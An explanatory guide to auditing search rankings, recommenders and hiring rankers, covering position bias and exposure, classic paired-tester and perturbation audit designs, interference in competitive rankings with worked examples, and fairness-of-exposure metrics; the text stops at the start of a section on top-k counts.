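# How to audit recommenders, search rankings and other systems that allocate attention

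## What sets a ranking apart from a decision?

A ranking system orders competing items or selects among them. Examples include search engines, social media feeds, product recommendations, online ad delivery and software that sorts job applications. The items may be web pages, posts, products, adverts or people. Auditors gather evidence, often from the system's outputs alone, about whether it treats its users or items objectionably. They took much of their method from tests of single decisions, such as whether an employer calls an applicant back, and that method fits rankings badly.

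*Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) distinguishes classification, which labels each item independently of the others, from ranking, which positions items relative to each other. A bank classifies applicants if it lends to everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 90 percent. If one applicant's income turns out to be higher than the form stated, the bank's answer to her may change, but its answers to other applicants stay the same. A search page ranks its results, and only one can be first. The paper's running example is a university that scores eight applicants by adding up school grades and two test results, then interviews the top four. The fourth applicant has 10 points and the fifth has 8. If the fifth applicant's total rose to 11, the fourth would lose the interview despite still having 10 points.

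The line of business doesn't settle which kind of system it is. A bank with money for only 100 loans, which lends to the 100 best applicants, is running a ranking even if its letters speak of a decision. (Zehlike and colleagues treat picking a fixed number of candidates, with no order among them, as a special case of ranking.)

### Two sides, and an owner

A ranking affects both the people who read it and the people who are ranked or whose work is ranked. Researchers often call these groups consumers and providers, as Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues (2021) do in *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*. The two groups' interests only partly overlap. A traveller wants the best flight at the top of the list, while every airline wants its own flight there.

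The owner of the ranking may also have a stake in it. American Airlines launched the booking system SABRE in 1960 and later offered other airlines' flights on it. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts that employees learned users tended to choose the first flight on the screen, even when it was not the best match for the query. A group inside the company then began picking display criteria that favored American's own flights, a practice they called "screen science". When travel agents and competitors noticed, the airline's president told Congress that preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

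### Attention and what justifies it

Screen science worked because of position bias, which is the share of viewers who look at a given position regardless of what the system shows there. An item's exposure is the total attention it can expect from all the positions it gets over many rankings. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) describes exposure as the scarce resource that ranking systems distribute, since a job applicant's chance of an interview or a host's chance of renting out a room depends heavily on it.

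Attention falls off steeply down a ranking. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), the press release on its decision against Google's shopping service, reports that the top generic result on a desktop search page gets about 35 percent of all clicks on generic results, while the first result on page two gets about 1 percent. Some of that gap reflects relevance, because a good search engine puts better results higher. But moving the same result from first to third place cut its clicks by about half. Clicks are only a proxy for attention, but a drop that large is hard to explain without position bias.

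Merit is the quality someone uses to justify exposure, usually an estimate of relevance in practice. Singh and Joachims imagine a site that shows employers six applicants for a software job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77 percent of the employers who run the search find that applicant relevant. Sorting by relevance puts the men in the first three places. Under a standard assumption about how attention declines with rank, the women then receive about 45 percent less exposure than the men, although average relevance differs by only 0.03. (The paper gives the figure as 30 percent, which seems to be the gap in percentage points.) Singh and Joachims note in a footnote that bias among 3 percent of employers could produce the whole difference in relevance. An auditor who judges exposure against measured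 merit may therefore miss some of the bias the audit was meant to find.

Personalisation and feedback loops also complicate audits of modern ranking systems. Personalisation tailors a ranking to each user, using data such as location or past clicks, so there is no single ranking to inspect. Northeastern University's Algorithm Auditing Research Group, on its site *Auditing Algorithms @ Northeastern*, gives Google's search results and Facebook's news feed as examples of personalisation. In a feedback loop, a system's rankings shape the behaviour from which it later learns. A video near the top gets clicks partly because of its position, and if the system then counts those clicks as evidence of relevance, the video stays near the top.

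### What an audit is and who does it

Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in a survey also called *Auditing Algorithms*, define an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and possible effects on the world. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) defines an audit more loosely, as an empirical study that investigates an algorithmic system for potentially problematic behaviour. The looser definition suits rankings better because it includes experiments that a company runs on its own users, which can answer questions that outside querying cannot.

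Companies are in some ways best placed to audit their own systems. AlgorithmWatch points out in *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) that only they know who their users are and have unlimited access to the software. Twitter published a randomised experiment on several million users in 2021. But few companies are credible enough for outsiders to take such results seriously. One answer is to hire an auditor, and Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires such audits.

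Regulators can compel companies to hand over evidence that others have to guess at. In the Google case, the Commission analysed around 1.7 billion search queries alongside internal documents, traffic data and experiments on how visibility affects clicks. It concluded that Google had given its own comparison-shopping service prominent placement while demoting rivals, and fined the company €2.42 billion. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024, as SCL reported in *Google fined 2.4bn euros for preferring its own comparison shopping service* (2024). Online safety regulators have broader questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a research body, suggested that they might ask whether a platform disproportionately spreads COVID-19 misinformation or recommends harmful material to children. It also observed little agreement on how they should find out.

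Everyone else works from outside. Academic groups do most of the published work, journalists do some, and ordinary users occasionally do better than either. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a picture of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell to show that the site's automatic cropping cut out the man with the darker skin. Twitter later deactivated the algorithm, AlgorithmWatch reports, and further study found that it did favour certain skin tones.

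### From paired house-hunters to the perturbation test

The user with the two politicians was using a version of an old design. *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* (Turner and James, 2015) traces it to community audits of American housing in the 1950s. Two testers, one white and one from a racial minority, asked the same housing provider about the same type of home. The organisers matched the testers so that their incomes and housing needs looked alike and race was the only readily apparent difference. Each tester separately recorded how the provider had treated them. In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development used the method in a national study of 3,264 paired tests across 40 metropolitan areas, and found widespread discrimination against African Americans.

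The two testers in a pair were never perfectly comparable, since another customer might rent the advertised flat between their visits. So besides the gross measure, the share of tests in which the white tester did better, many researchers report a net measure, which subtracts the share in which the minority tester did better. In the study of 2000, the department also ran a small number of three-person tests, each with two testers of the same race, to see how much treatment varied by chance. The results suggested that most, if not all, of the treatment favouring minority testers was random. One customer's success in renting a flat changed what the next could be offered, and rankings have a larger version of this problem.

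Audits of hiring could use written applications instead of actors. *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* (Gaddis, 2017) dates the first such correspondence audit to Britain in 1969, when two researchers answered 128 job postings with pairs of applications, one from a British-born white applicant and the other from an immigrant. Later American studies sent out equivalent CVs under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compared how employers responded. This design is appealing because the CVs match on everything relevant to the job, so a systematic difference in responses points to the name as the cause.

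Software makes the procedure even easier, because a tester can submit the same file twice with one attribute changed and the rest held fixed, and see whether the output changes. This is called a perturbation test. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) at the staffing company ManpowerGroup use language models to write neutral CVs and then add a single signal of, say, age, sex or disability without changing the qualifications. A ranking model of the type recruiters use compares each version with a job description. In their demonstration, with 100 base candidates, 5 jobs and 9 altered versions, the shifts in score stayed within tolerance for every alteration, but the average change in rank produced borderline findings. How far a small shift in score moves a candidate in the ranking depends on how close the other candidates' scores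 are.

### The designs of 2014

Sandvig and colleagues proposed extending the audit study from landlords and employers to internet platforms. The large difference they saw was that housing audits estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered individually, whereas a search engine audit is in practice an audit of Google, which can resist it. Their paper set out five audit designs, and much of the field still uses its terms.

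The most obvious kind of audit is the code audit, in which researchers obtain and examine the algorithm, roughly as the SABRE rule made possible. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that it would achieve much. Publishing the code helps spammers, and nobody can tell what a large ranking system will do by reading its code, because its behaviour also depends on the data that goes in. Reddit had published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did.

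A "noninvasive user audit" is essentially a user survey in which researchers ask people what they saw or have them share their searches and results. It doesn't disturb the platform. But memory is unreliable, the sample may miss the groups that matter, and without random assignment it is hard to tell what caused any difference between users.

In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated requests to the platform and records the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* counted 76,897 micro-genres of film on Netflix this way. Like the survey, scraping is weak at establishing causes. In 2014 it was also legally risky, because platforms' terms of service often forbid it and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime.

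A sock puppet is an account that researchers run to imitate a user and record what a platform shows it. This design comes closest to the old paired test, since the researchers decide exactly how two accounts differ. It carries the same legal risks as scraping, and the platform may also claim that the false data harmed it. Sandvig and colleagues thought the design would be unworkable in many important situations. They put most hope in the crowdsourced audit, in which researchers pay or persuade real people to do what the sock puppets would have done. They preferred it largely because hiring a person to act like a computer program seemed legally safer than using a program to act like a person, a distinction they admitted was absurd.

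In practice, however, scraping has been the most common method. Among the 176 platform audits up to the end of 2024 that Urman and colleagues reviewed, 87 used scraping without personalisation and 48 used scraping that modelled particular users, usually with sock puppets. Another 32 used crowdsourcing, three were experiments led by platforms, and only one was a code audit, of open-source news apps. The use of the labels has also changed. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of AI recommendations for restaurants, cafes and bars, uses the 2014 scheme to describe itself as a "noninvasive, sock-puppet audit", which combines two designs that Sandvig and colleagues kept separate.

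### Why rankings resist the old test

Rankings are awkward to test with any of the five designs because candidates compete for places. If an auditor alters one CV and it rises, another candidate falls, so the test changes an outcome it was supposed to hold fixed. Statisticians call this interference. The result also depends on who else is in the pool, so the same alteration might move a candidate twenty places in one pool and none in another.

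Rankings also depend on history. A recommender draws on what the user did before and on how other users reacted, so AlgorithmWatch concludes that nobody can run exactly the same experiment on one twice. If an account watches a video in the first run, that view becomes part of its history in the second. Using a fresh account for each run avoids this problem, but other people's clicks still change the system between runs.

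Some effects appear only in the aggregate. In 2012 a group of YouTube uploaders began making videos with their own cleavage as the thumbnail and marking them as responses to popular topical videos, so that the site would recommend them to the same audience. Sandvig and colleagues point out that one such recommendation to one viewer could have many causes, and that it becomes a problem only if YouTube routinely steers people who follow politics to such videos, though an individual viewer may have no complaint. They also cite a researcher who found that Google's own health site always came first when he searched for health terms. Someone looking up a symptom there could get a good answer and would have no reason to wonder which other sites had lost a visitor.

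## Why can't a ranking be tested one case at a time?

Reading a perturbation test as a measure of bias assumes that what happens to one candidate depends only on how the system treats that candidate, not on how it treats others. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. It is reasonable for a bank that lends to everyone above a threshold, but it fails whenever candidates compete for a fixed number of places, because the system's treatment of one candidate then affects the outcomes of others, which is called interference.

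Suppose there are n units, which may be applicants, posts or users. Let Zᵢ be 1 if unit i gets some treatment (a different name on the CV, say) and 0 if it doesn't, and let Z be the list of all n assignments. A potential outcome is what would happen to a unit under a given assignment, whether or not anyone ever tries it. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems*, write it as Yᵢ(Zᵢ) when there is no interference and as Yᵢ(Z) when there is. Without interference, every unit has two potential outcomes, and the effect of the treatment is the difference between them. With interference, a unit may have as many as 2ⁿ potential outcomes, so the effect on unit i is undefined until someone specifies what the other units get.

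Usually most of those possibilities don't matter. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, use an exposure mapping, a rule that sorts the assignments into the few conditions that matter to a given unit. (Exposure here means contact with the treatment, not attention.) Their example is an anti-conflict programme in middle schools, where a student could be exposed by taking part or only through friends who took part. An effect is then the average outcome under one condition minus the average under another. The researcher has to judge how far the interference reaches. SUTVA is the special case where only a unit's own assignment matters. At the opposite extreme, every assignment puts a unit in a different condition, and Aronow and Samii see no meaningful way to estimate the average effects of particular conditions.

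The school programme's effects spread between friends. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) distinguishes such social spillovers from competitive ones, in which treating one party affects its competitors. Rankings produce competitive spillovers because moving one item up moves at least one other item down.

### Direct, spillover and total effects

The usual vocabulary comes from Hudgens and Halloran's 2008 work and is easiest to follow with vaccines as the example. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* sets out their definitions. Let Ȳ(z; α) be the average infection rate among people with vaccination status z (1 for vaccinated, 0 for not) in a group where a share α is vaccinated.

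The direct effect, Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(1; α), compares unvaccinated with vaccinated people at the same coverage. The indirect or spillover effect, Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(0; α′), compares people of the same status at two levels of coverage. The total effect, Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(1; α′), changes both things at once, and it equals a direct effect plus a spillover effect. There is also an overall effect, which compares the typical person at two levels of coverage, whatever that person's own status. (Names vary. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* calls the total effect "composite".)

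If coverage goes from nobody to everybody, the total and overall effects both equal the difference between everyone being under one policy and everyone being under the other. According to Shekhar and Howard, platforms usually want this number from an experiment because they are deciding whether to apply a change to the whole platform. Someone deciding whether to ban a practice wants it too.

### Eight applicants and four places

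Eight applicants compete for a shortlist of four. Those in group B have scores of .80, .78, .76 and .74, and those in group A have .79, .77, .75 and .73. Sorting by score gives each group two places. If the system adds .035 to every score in group A, those scores rise to .825, .805, .785 and .765. Group A then gets three places, and group B loses one of its two.

An auditor who doesn't know about the bonus relabels the Bs as As, one at a time, and reruns the ranking each time. The second B goes from .78 to .815 and makes the shortlist. The third goes from .76 to .795 and also makes it. The fourth reaches only .775 and stays out. So two of the three excluded Bs make the shortlist when relabeled separately. If the auditor relabels all four Bs together, the shortlist has two from each group, and the Bs gain only one place, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the separate tests that bias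 deprived the group of two places.

| Applicant | Score | As labelled | Relabelled alone | All four relabelled | Direct effect | Spillover effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First B | .80 | in | in | in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | .78 | out | in | in | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Third B | .76 | out | in | out | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Fourth B | .74 | out | out | out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group B | | 1 place | | 2 places | +2 | −1 | +1 |

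In both successful tests, the third A, who scored .785, loses her seat, and only one person can take it. The third B gets in if she alone has the bonus, but comes fifth if the second B has it too.

Testing the As instead doesn't help. Two of the three shortlisted As would each lose their place if relabelled alone, but the group would lose only one place if the bonus were removed from all of them. The gap between the two counts can be much larger. If twenty Bs scored just below the cut, each might get in when relabelled alone, even though there are only four places.

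Both counts are correct. The second and third B each have a real complaint, because the system would have shortlisted either one if that candidate had been an A, and that is what a person seeking redress cares about. But adding up the complaints doesn't give the effect of the policy.

### What happens to the rest of the pool

Recent hiring audits treat the competing candidates in quite different ways. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026), Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues at the freelance marketplace Malt keep every competitor fixed and insert first the masculine and then the feminine version of a single profile. The difference in rank between the two versions is a direct effect.

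At the other extreme, Yashwant and colleagues rank each altered version only against candidates with the same alteration, so that, for example, all the CVs with one set of signals compete among themselves. If a system takes .035 off every woman's score, an all-female list has the same order as the neutral list, and so the same shortlist. Their rank and shortlist measures can therefore detect only effects that differ between candidates, and the audit relies on a separate comparison of scores to detect a uniform effect.

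*Individually Fair Ranking* (2021) considers a third hypothetical, in which every candidate's gender is flipped at once. Among the eight applicants, that swap moves the bonus to the Bs and produces a shortlist of three Bs and one A, a gain of two places for the Bs. Relabelling only the Bs gained them one place, and ranking the relabelled Bs in a separate list would show no change. Because the same .035 bonus gives three different results, an auditor has to choose the estimand, the exact quantity to be measured, before putting a number on the bias.

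Audits of human employers have this problem too. Economists often send several fictional applications to the same vacancy, half with each type of name. If two have white-sounding names and two have black-sounding ones, each black-named applicant competes against two white names and one black, while each white-named applicant competes against one white name and two black. The name and the competition therefore change together. Phillips (2019), in *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities are Present?*, reanalyzed data from several such experiments and found that applicants who happened to face stronger competition got more callbacks, the opposite of what a fixed shortlist would suggest. In an earlier draft, Phillips (2017) estimated that improving one applicant raised the others' response rates by 31 percent of the benefit to that applicant, averaged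 over seven experiments. One possible explanation is that an employer who sees a few weak applications gives up on the whole batch and posts the ad again.

The draft models the chance of a callback as α + βT + δβ(K − 1)T̄. Here T is 1 for an applicant with a black-sounding name, K is the number of fictional applications per vacancy, and T̄ is the share of the other applications that have black-sounding names. β is the direct effect, and δ sets the size and direction of the spillover. If the names are split evenly, T̄ is 1/(K − 1) lower for an applicant with a black-sounding name than for one with a white-sounding name, so the difference in callback rates is β(1 − δ). A positive δ therefore hides part of the discrimination. In the published version, adjusting for the pool raises measured discrimination by 30 percent on average, under one reasonable set of assumptions. In a ranking with a fixed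 number of places, δ would normally be negative, because a better rival can only push a candidate down. The same design would then overstate the direct effect.

Phillips proposes sending one application per vacancy, or assigning the names independently, to recover the direct effect. Measuring the total effect requires changing the treatment of many competing units together, such as whole clusters of users or everyone during alternating periods.

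### The account's past

Interference can also come from a unit's own past, because changing recommendations today can affect behaviour tomorrow. Shekhar and Howard therefore let a user's condition depend on the platform's history as well as on who is getting the treatment now.

A video site might pick recommendations based on the last 100 videos an account watched. An auditor who swaps one of those videos changes 1 percent of the evidence and will usually get the same list back. Repeating the test for each video could produce the same list 100 times, even though the history determines the whole list. Changing the gender on the account's profile may also do little, because the profile field adds hardly anything if the viewing history already suggests a young man. This is one reason researchers who run fake accounts often build up a viewing history as well. A one-request test also misses any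 feedback loop, because the auditor stops recording before the first list can affect the second.

Even decisions that look independent can be affected by earlier cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a computed risk score for defendants with even case numbers and no score for the others. The analysis relied on the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which here means that showing the score in one case had no effect on the decision in another. But judges like to be consistent, so one who gets a score in only half her cases might ignore it in all of them, yet follow it if it came with every case. Raji and Liu prove that this behaviour violates SUTVA, and that the assumption also fails if the judge tires of "high risk" warnings or loses trust after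 seeing the score go wrong. The trial may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if the court used the score in every case. The same concern applies to a recruiter who works through ranked lists all day.

### When several causes are each enough

If two components are each sufficient for an outcome, removing either one alone doesn't change it, so testing them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. Large recommenders contain a lot of this redundancy. Many run several retrieval routes side by side, such as one that selects popular items and another that selects items similar users liked. The system merges the selections, and a ranking model orders the items that remain.

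Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FunnelAudit*, show how much an auditor with inside access can learn from auditing a single outcome in such a system. They rebuilt a recommender with nine retrieval routes, each of which the auditor can switch off. After every change they recompute all the later stages, because switching off a route changes the inputs to the merging step and the ranking model.

The test for responsibility adapts a 2004 definition by Chockler and Halpern. A route is responsible for an outcome if there is a set W of other switches such that flipping W alone leaves the outcome unchanged, but flipping W and turning off the route reverses it. If κ is the size of the smallest such set, the route's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + κ). The ordinary one-at-a-time test detects only routes with κ = 0, where turning off the route reverses the outcome without flipping any other switch.

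In one example, the film *Mary Poppins* misses a user's top ten. Seven of the nine routes nominate it, and the ranking model puts it 15th. The audit examines SimpleX-I2I, one of the two routes that didn't nominate it. The film stays out of the top ten if SimpleX-I2I alone is switched off, or if three other routes are. If all four are switched off, it comes in sixth. SimpleX-I2I had been supporting rival films, which filled the limited places in the merged list. Its degree of responsibility for the film's exclusion is 1/4. Inspecting only the routes that nominated the film would have missed this effect.

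Li and colleagues ran the audit on 258,809 user-item pairs from one film dataset and two shopping datasets. Switching off one control at a time recovered only 0.36 to 7.45 percent of the responsibilities they found, depending on the dataset and the merging rule, because the rest involved at least one other switch. Testing 128 random combinations for each pair and control recovered roughly 71 to 94 percent. The average degree of responsibility was between .15 and .27. The low recovery rate from single switches is striking, but part of it follows from the definition, which counts a route as responsible even if it matters only after five others have been removed. A reader who thinks a cause should make a difference on its own will find the low rate less serious.

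An item in the top ten always has at least one responsible route, because switching off every route removes it. For items left out, the audit found a responsible control in only 2.44 to 10.20 percent of cases. The rest stayed out under every permitted combination of switches, so something else must have excluded them, perhaps the ranking model, which the audit reran but did not examine. A seller who complains that their items don't appear would usually learn only that none of the nine routes was responsible.

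The findings also depend on how the system merges its nominations. Some pairs of merging rules disagreed in under 1 percent of cases about whether an item appeared. Yet when two rules agreed that an item was excluded, 21 to 54 percent of the routes named as responsible under either rule were named under only one. The number of reruns also doubles with each added switch, from 512 per request with nine switches to 1,024 with ten, and Li and colleagues don't claim that the method would be feasible on a full-sized commercial system. Outsiders can't use it at all because they have no access to the switches.

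### What a single-case test can still show

A perturbation test is still good evidence that a system uses an attribute. If an auditor changes only the label, keeps the pool and history fixed, and repeatedly sees a different order, then the label (or the wording that signals it) caused the change. Interference becomes a problem only when the auditor tries to extend that finding to a larger scale. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) addresses a deliberately narrow question of this kind, whether a scoring system's use of stand-ins for protected attributes changed one specific decision. An auditor needs only query access to answer it.

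Jouanneau and colleagues compared 11 text-matching models on masculine and feminine versions of synthetic freelancer profiles in five languages. In English and Dutch, the two versions ranked almost identically. In French, one widely used model, E5 (base), moved profiles by an average of 525 places, and nearly all the movement favoured the masculine version. Most of those shifts happened far below anything a recruiter would read, but when at least one version made the top ten, both did in only 20 percent of cases. Another model, Arctic Embed (m), also responded to grammatical gender, moving French profiles by 162 places on average, but with almost no lean towards either gender. The English result is weaker evidence than it looks because the English versions differed by just a few pronouns. Jouanneau and colleagues warn against reading good results as evidence that a model is fair.

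A relabelling test may also miss a bonus because the candidates' scores are too far apart. If the eight applicants' scores had been .05 apart instead of .01, a bonus of .035 would not have changed anyone's place, and every relabelling test would have come back clean with the bonus still in the software. An auditor who can see the scores would notice the bonus, but one who sees only the order needs to try pools in which the candidates are close together.

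Finally, a system can ignore group labels and still distribute attention very unequally. It may use something correlated with group membership, such as career gaps, which a test that changes only the name leaves the same. Or it may turn small differences in estimated merit into large differences in exposure, as with the six applicants for the software job. Without the bonus, relabelling any of the eight applicants has no effect, but the best B still scores .80 and the best A .79. If a thousand employers with one vacancy each run the same search and interview only the top person, the B gets all thousand interviews.

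## How is exposure measured, and when is it shared fairly?

All thousand employers in that example saw the same list. If half of them had seen the best A on top instead, the two leaders would each have got 500 interviews. A single list has only one first place, so it can't share exposure evenly. Researchers therefore measure exposure over all the lists that a system shows.

### From positions to exposure

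Suppose a system ranks n items. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that item i appears in position j, and let vⱼ be the position bias at j. Singh and Joachims multiply the two and add up the results over all positions:

Exposure(i) = Pᵢ₁v₁ + Pᵢ₂v₂ + … + Pᵢₙvₙ

If an item spends half its time in first place, where every viewer looks, and half in third, where half of them look, its exposure is 0.75.

The probabilities fit in a square table with a row for each item and a column for each position. Every row adds up to 1 because an item always appears somewhere, and every column adds up to 1 because exactly one item fills each position. Such a table is called a doubly stochastic matrix. By a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, every such table is a weighted mixture of fixed rankings. For n items, (n − 1)² + 1 rankings are enough. This makes fair rankings much easier to compute. Six items have 720 possible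 orders, but their table has only 36 entries, and both exposure and usefulness to the viewer are simple sums over those entries. Standard software can find the most useful table that meets a fairness condition. The designer then splits it into at most 26 fixed rankings and shows each with a probability equal to its weight in the mixture.

An auditor can estimate the same table by repeating a search and counting how often each item lands in each place. But Singh and Joachims suggest that, for usability, a user who repeats a search should get the same order again, so the order may vary only between users. An auditor who repeated the search from one account would then see a fixed order and wrongly conclude that the site never rotates its results.

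### How much attention does a position get?

Eye-tracking studies use a camera to record which results people look at. This measures attention directly, but usually for a small number of people in a laboratory. A swap experiment uses real traffic. The platform swaps, say, the first and third results in a random share of searches and compares the clicks. If people click exactly when they look at a result and find it relevant, an item's click rate is its relevance times the position bias, which is the probability that people look at that position. Because the same items appear in both positions, relevance cancels out and the ratio of click rates equals the ratio of position biases.

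Many fairness studies assume a curve for how attention falls with position instead of measuring it. Singh and Joachims use 1/log₂(1 + j) for position j, borrowed from a standard score for search quality. It gives the first six positions weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) mostly uses steeper curves. In one, attention halves with each place and stops after the fifth, and in another the top item gets all of it. The European Commission found that a result lost about half its clicks when it moved from first to third place, which matches the logarithmic curve. The curve seems to fit poorly further down. It gives the eleventh result 28 percent of the first one's attention, but the first result on Google's second page got about 3 percent as many clicks as the top result. Differences in relevance probably don't fully explain that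 gap.

These curves also assume that attention depends on position alone. In *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation*, Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022) consider outliers, which draw more attention than their position would predict. An example is a paper with thousands of citations in a list where the others have a few dozen. They knew of no study that had measured the attention curve for lists with outliers, so they propose showing fewer such lists. Different sets of fixed rankings can often be mixed to produce the same table of probabilities, and their method searches for a set in which the highly cited paper appears beside others like it. In their tests, far fewer lists contained an outlier, with no loss of fairness or usefulness. This helps designers, but an auditor who can't change the rankings can only report how many lists contain an outlier.

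### The six applicants again

In Singh and Joachims' example, three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have scores of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance gives the men 1 + 0.631 + 0.500 = 2.131 units of exposure and the women 0.431 + 0.387 + 0.356 = 1.174, or 45 percent less. The gap depends heavily on how steeply attention is assumed to fall with rank. If attention halved at each position, the women would get 87.5 percent less exposure than the men.

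The simplest criterion is equal average exposure for the two groups:

Exposure(men) = Exposure(women)

Singh and Joachims call this demographic parity. Their second criterion makes exposure proportional to merit, here the group's average relevance:

Exposure(men) / Merit(men) = Exposure(women) / Merit(women)

Average merit is 0.79 for the men and 0.76 for the women, so the men should get 1.04 times as much exposure. Sorting by relevance gives them 1.82 times as much.

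Rotation can fix this. Suppose the site lists the men first with probability p and the women first otherwise, keeping the order within each group. The men's exposure is then 2.131p + 1.174(1 − p). Their proportional share of the total is 3.305 × 0.79/1.55 = 1.684, so p must be about 0.53. To measure how this affects employers, Singh and Joachims multiply each applicant's exposure by their relevance and add up the results. Rotation lowers this sum, the user utility, from 2.581 to 2.568, about half a percent.

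| What the site shows | Men's exposure | Women's exposure | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men always first | 2.13 | 1.17 | none |
| Men first 53% of the time, women first 47% | 1.68 | 1.62 | 0.52% |
| Men first 50% of the time, women first 50% | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0.56% |
| Men and women alternating, a man on top 57% of the time | 1.68 | 1.62 | 0.40% |

The last row meets the proportional criterion with less loss of ranking quality because three slightly weaker applicants never push a strong one below second place.

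Fair exposure reduces utility only slightly here because the applicants are almost equally relevant. Singh and Joachims also consider three women with relevance of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 alongside three men with 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80. In that case, equal exposure would reduce employers' utility by at least 21 percent. Exposure proportional to relevance is impossible, since the men would need about 40 times the women's exposure and no order of the six people gives them more than 1.82 times. Adding other applicants to the list would widen the range of possible ratios. An auditor who finds a violation should therefore first check whether any ranking of those items could have passed.

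A third criterion makes expected clicks, rather than exposure, proportional to merit. Expected clicks are exposure times relevance, so applying the criterion to each person separately requires everyone to have the same exposure. Singh and Joachims doubt that the criterion makes sense for individuals.

Group averages can also hide large differences in exposure between people of similar relevance. Under the 53 percent rotation, the best woman has an exposure of 0.70 and the third man has 0.43, although his relevance is 0.01 higher than hers. An auditor can test fairness to individuals by applying the proportional criterion to each person as a group of one.

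### Keeping accounts over many rankings

Biega and colleagues start from individuals and add up what each one gets over a whole series of rankings, which may answer different searches. Let Aᵢ be the attention that item i has received so far and Rᵢ the relevance it has accumulated, after rescaling both so that they add up to 1 within each ranking. Equity of attention holds if Aᵢ/Rᵢ is the same for every item. The distance from it is

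Unfairness = |A₁ − R₁| + |A₂ − R₂| + … + |Aₙ − Rₙ|

Before showing each new ranking, the algorithm searches for the order that keeps this sum lowest while meeting a minimum standard of quality. An item that has received less than its fair share of exposure moves up until the shortfall is gone.

Biega and colleagues tried this on Airbnb listings, using guests' ratings as relevance. In one test they repeated the same search 20,000 times and assumed that only the top listing got any attention. Sorting by rating increased unfairness by the same amount with every search. Without a quality limit, their algorithm brought unfairness back close to zero each time all the listings had taken a turn at the top. Geneva had 1,728 listings, so at one search an hour this would take 72 days. A host who needs a booking this month could lose out even if attention evens out over the season. The period over which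 fairness is measured matters even more when each person appears only occasionally. In data from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, most people appeared in few rankings, and evening out attention took longer.

In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) object to adding up exposure across searches, and instead measure it separately for each search. If exposure is added up, a flat that deserves more attention in searches for central Geneva might get it in searches for rooms near the airport, where it is less useful. A quality limit reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

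### Exposure against a target

One principle is that, for a given search, items of the same relevance grade should have the same expected exposure. The target for each item is the exposure it would get from an ideal system that always puts higher grades above lower ones and shuffles items within a grade.

Diaz and colleagues compare the average exposure each result gets with a target, which is the average exposure it would get from an ideal system. The ideal system ranks relevant results above irrelevant ones and orders equally relevant results at random. The score is the sum of the squared differences from the targets, so lower is better. For example, if two of four results are relevant and attention halves with each place, from 1 to 0.125, the target is 0.75 for each relevant result and 0.1875 for each irrelevant one. A fixed ranking with the relevant pair on top scores 0.13, and a random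 shuffle of all four scores 0.32. A fixed ranking can't score zero when two or more results are equally relevant, because it always puts one above the other.

If ε is the list of actual exposures and ε* the list of targets, the score splits into three parts:

‖ε − ε*‖² = ‖ε‖² − 2 ε·ε* + ‖ε*‖²

The first part, disparity, grows as exposure becomes more concentrated, whichever items receive it. In the example, a fixed ranking has the same disparity whether the relevant pair is at the top or the bottom. The second part measures how much exposure goes to relevant items, and the third is constant for a given search. An auditor can therefore see whether a poor score comes from concentrated exposure or from irrelevant results.

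Diaz and colleagues randomised 440 sets of search results from a 2004 research competition in two ways. One method favoured items with high scores, while the other swapped pairs regardless of score. The usual quality measure, computed on the original fixed lists, did not distinguish the two methods, but the exposure measure did. Fifty sampled rankings per search gave stable values, which suggests that an auditor who can draw independent samples may not need thousands.

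For the six applicants, this approach gives very different results from proportionality. If each relevance score counts as its own grade, the ideal system lists the men first every time, and sorting by relevance gets a perfect score. If the site grades all six simply as relevant, each should get 0.55 units of exposure, and the same ranking fails. The result therefore depends on how relevance scores are grouped into grades. Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that a group with lower grades will get less exposure under their main target, and suggest a different target where that is a concern.

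### Counting who is in the top k

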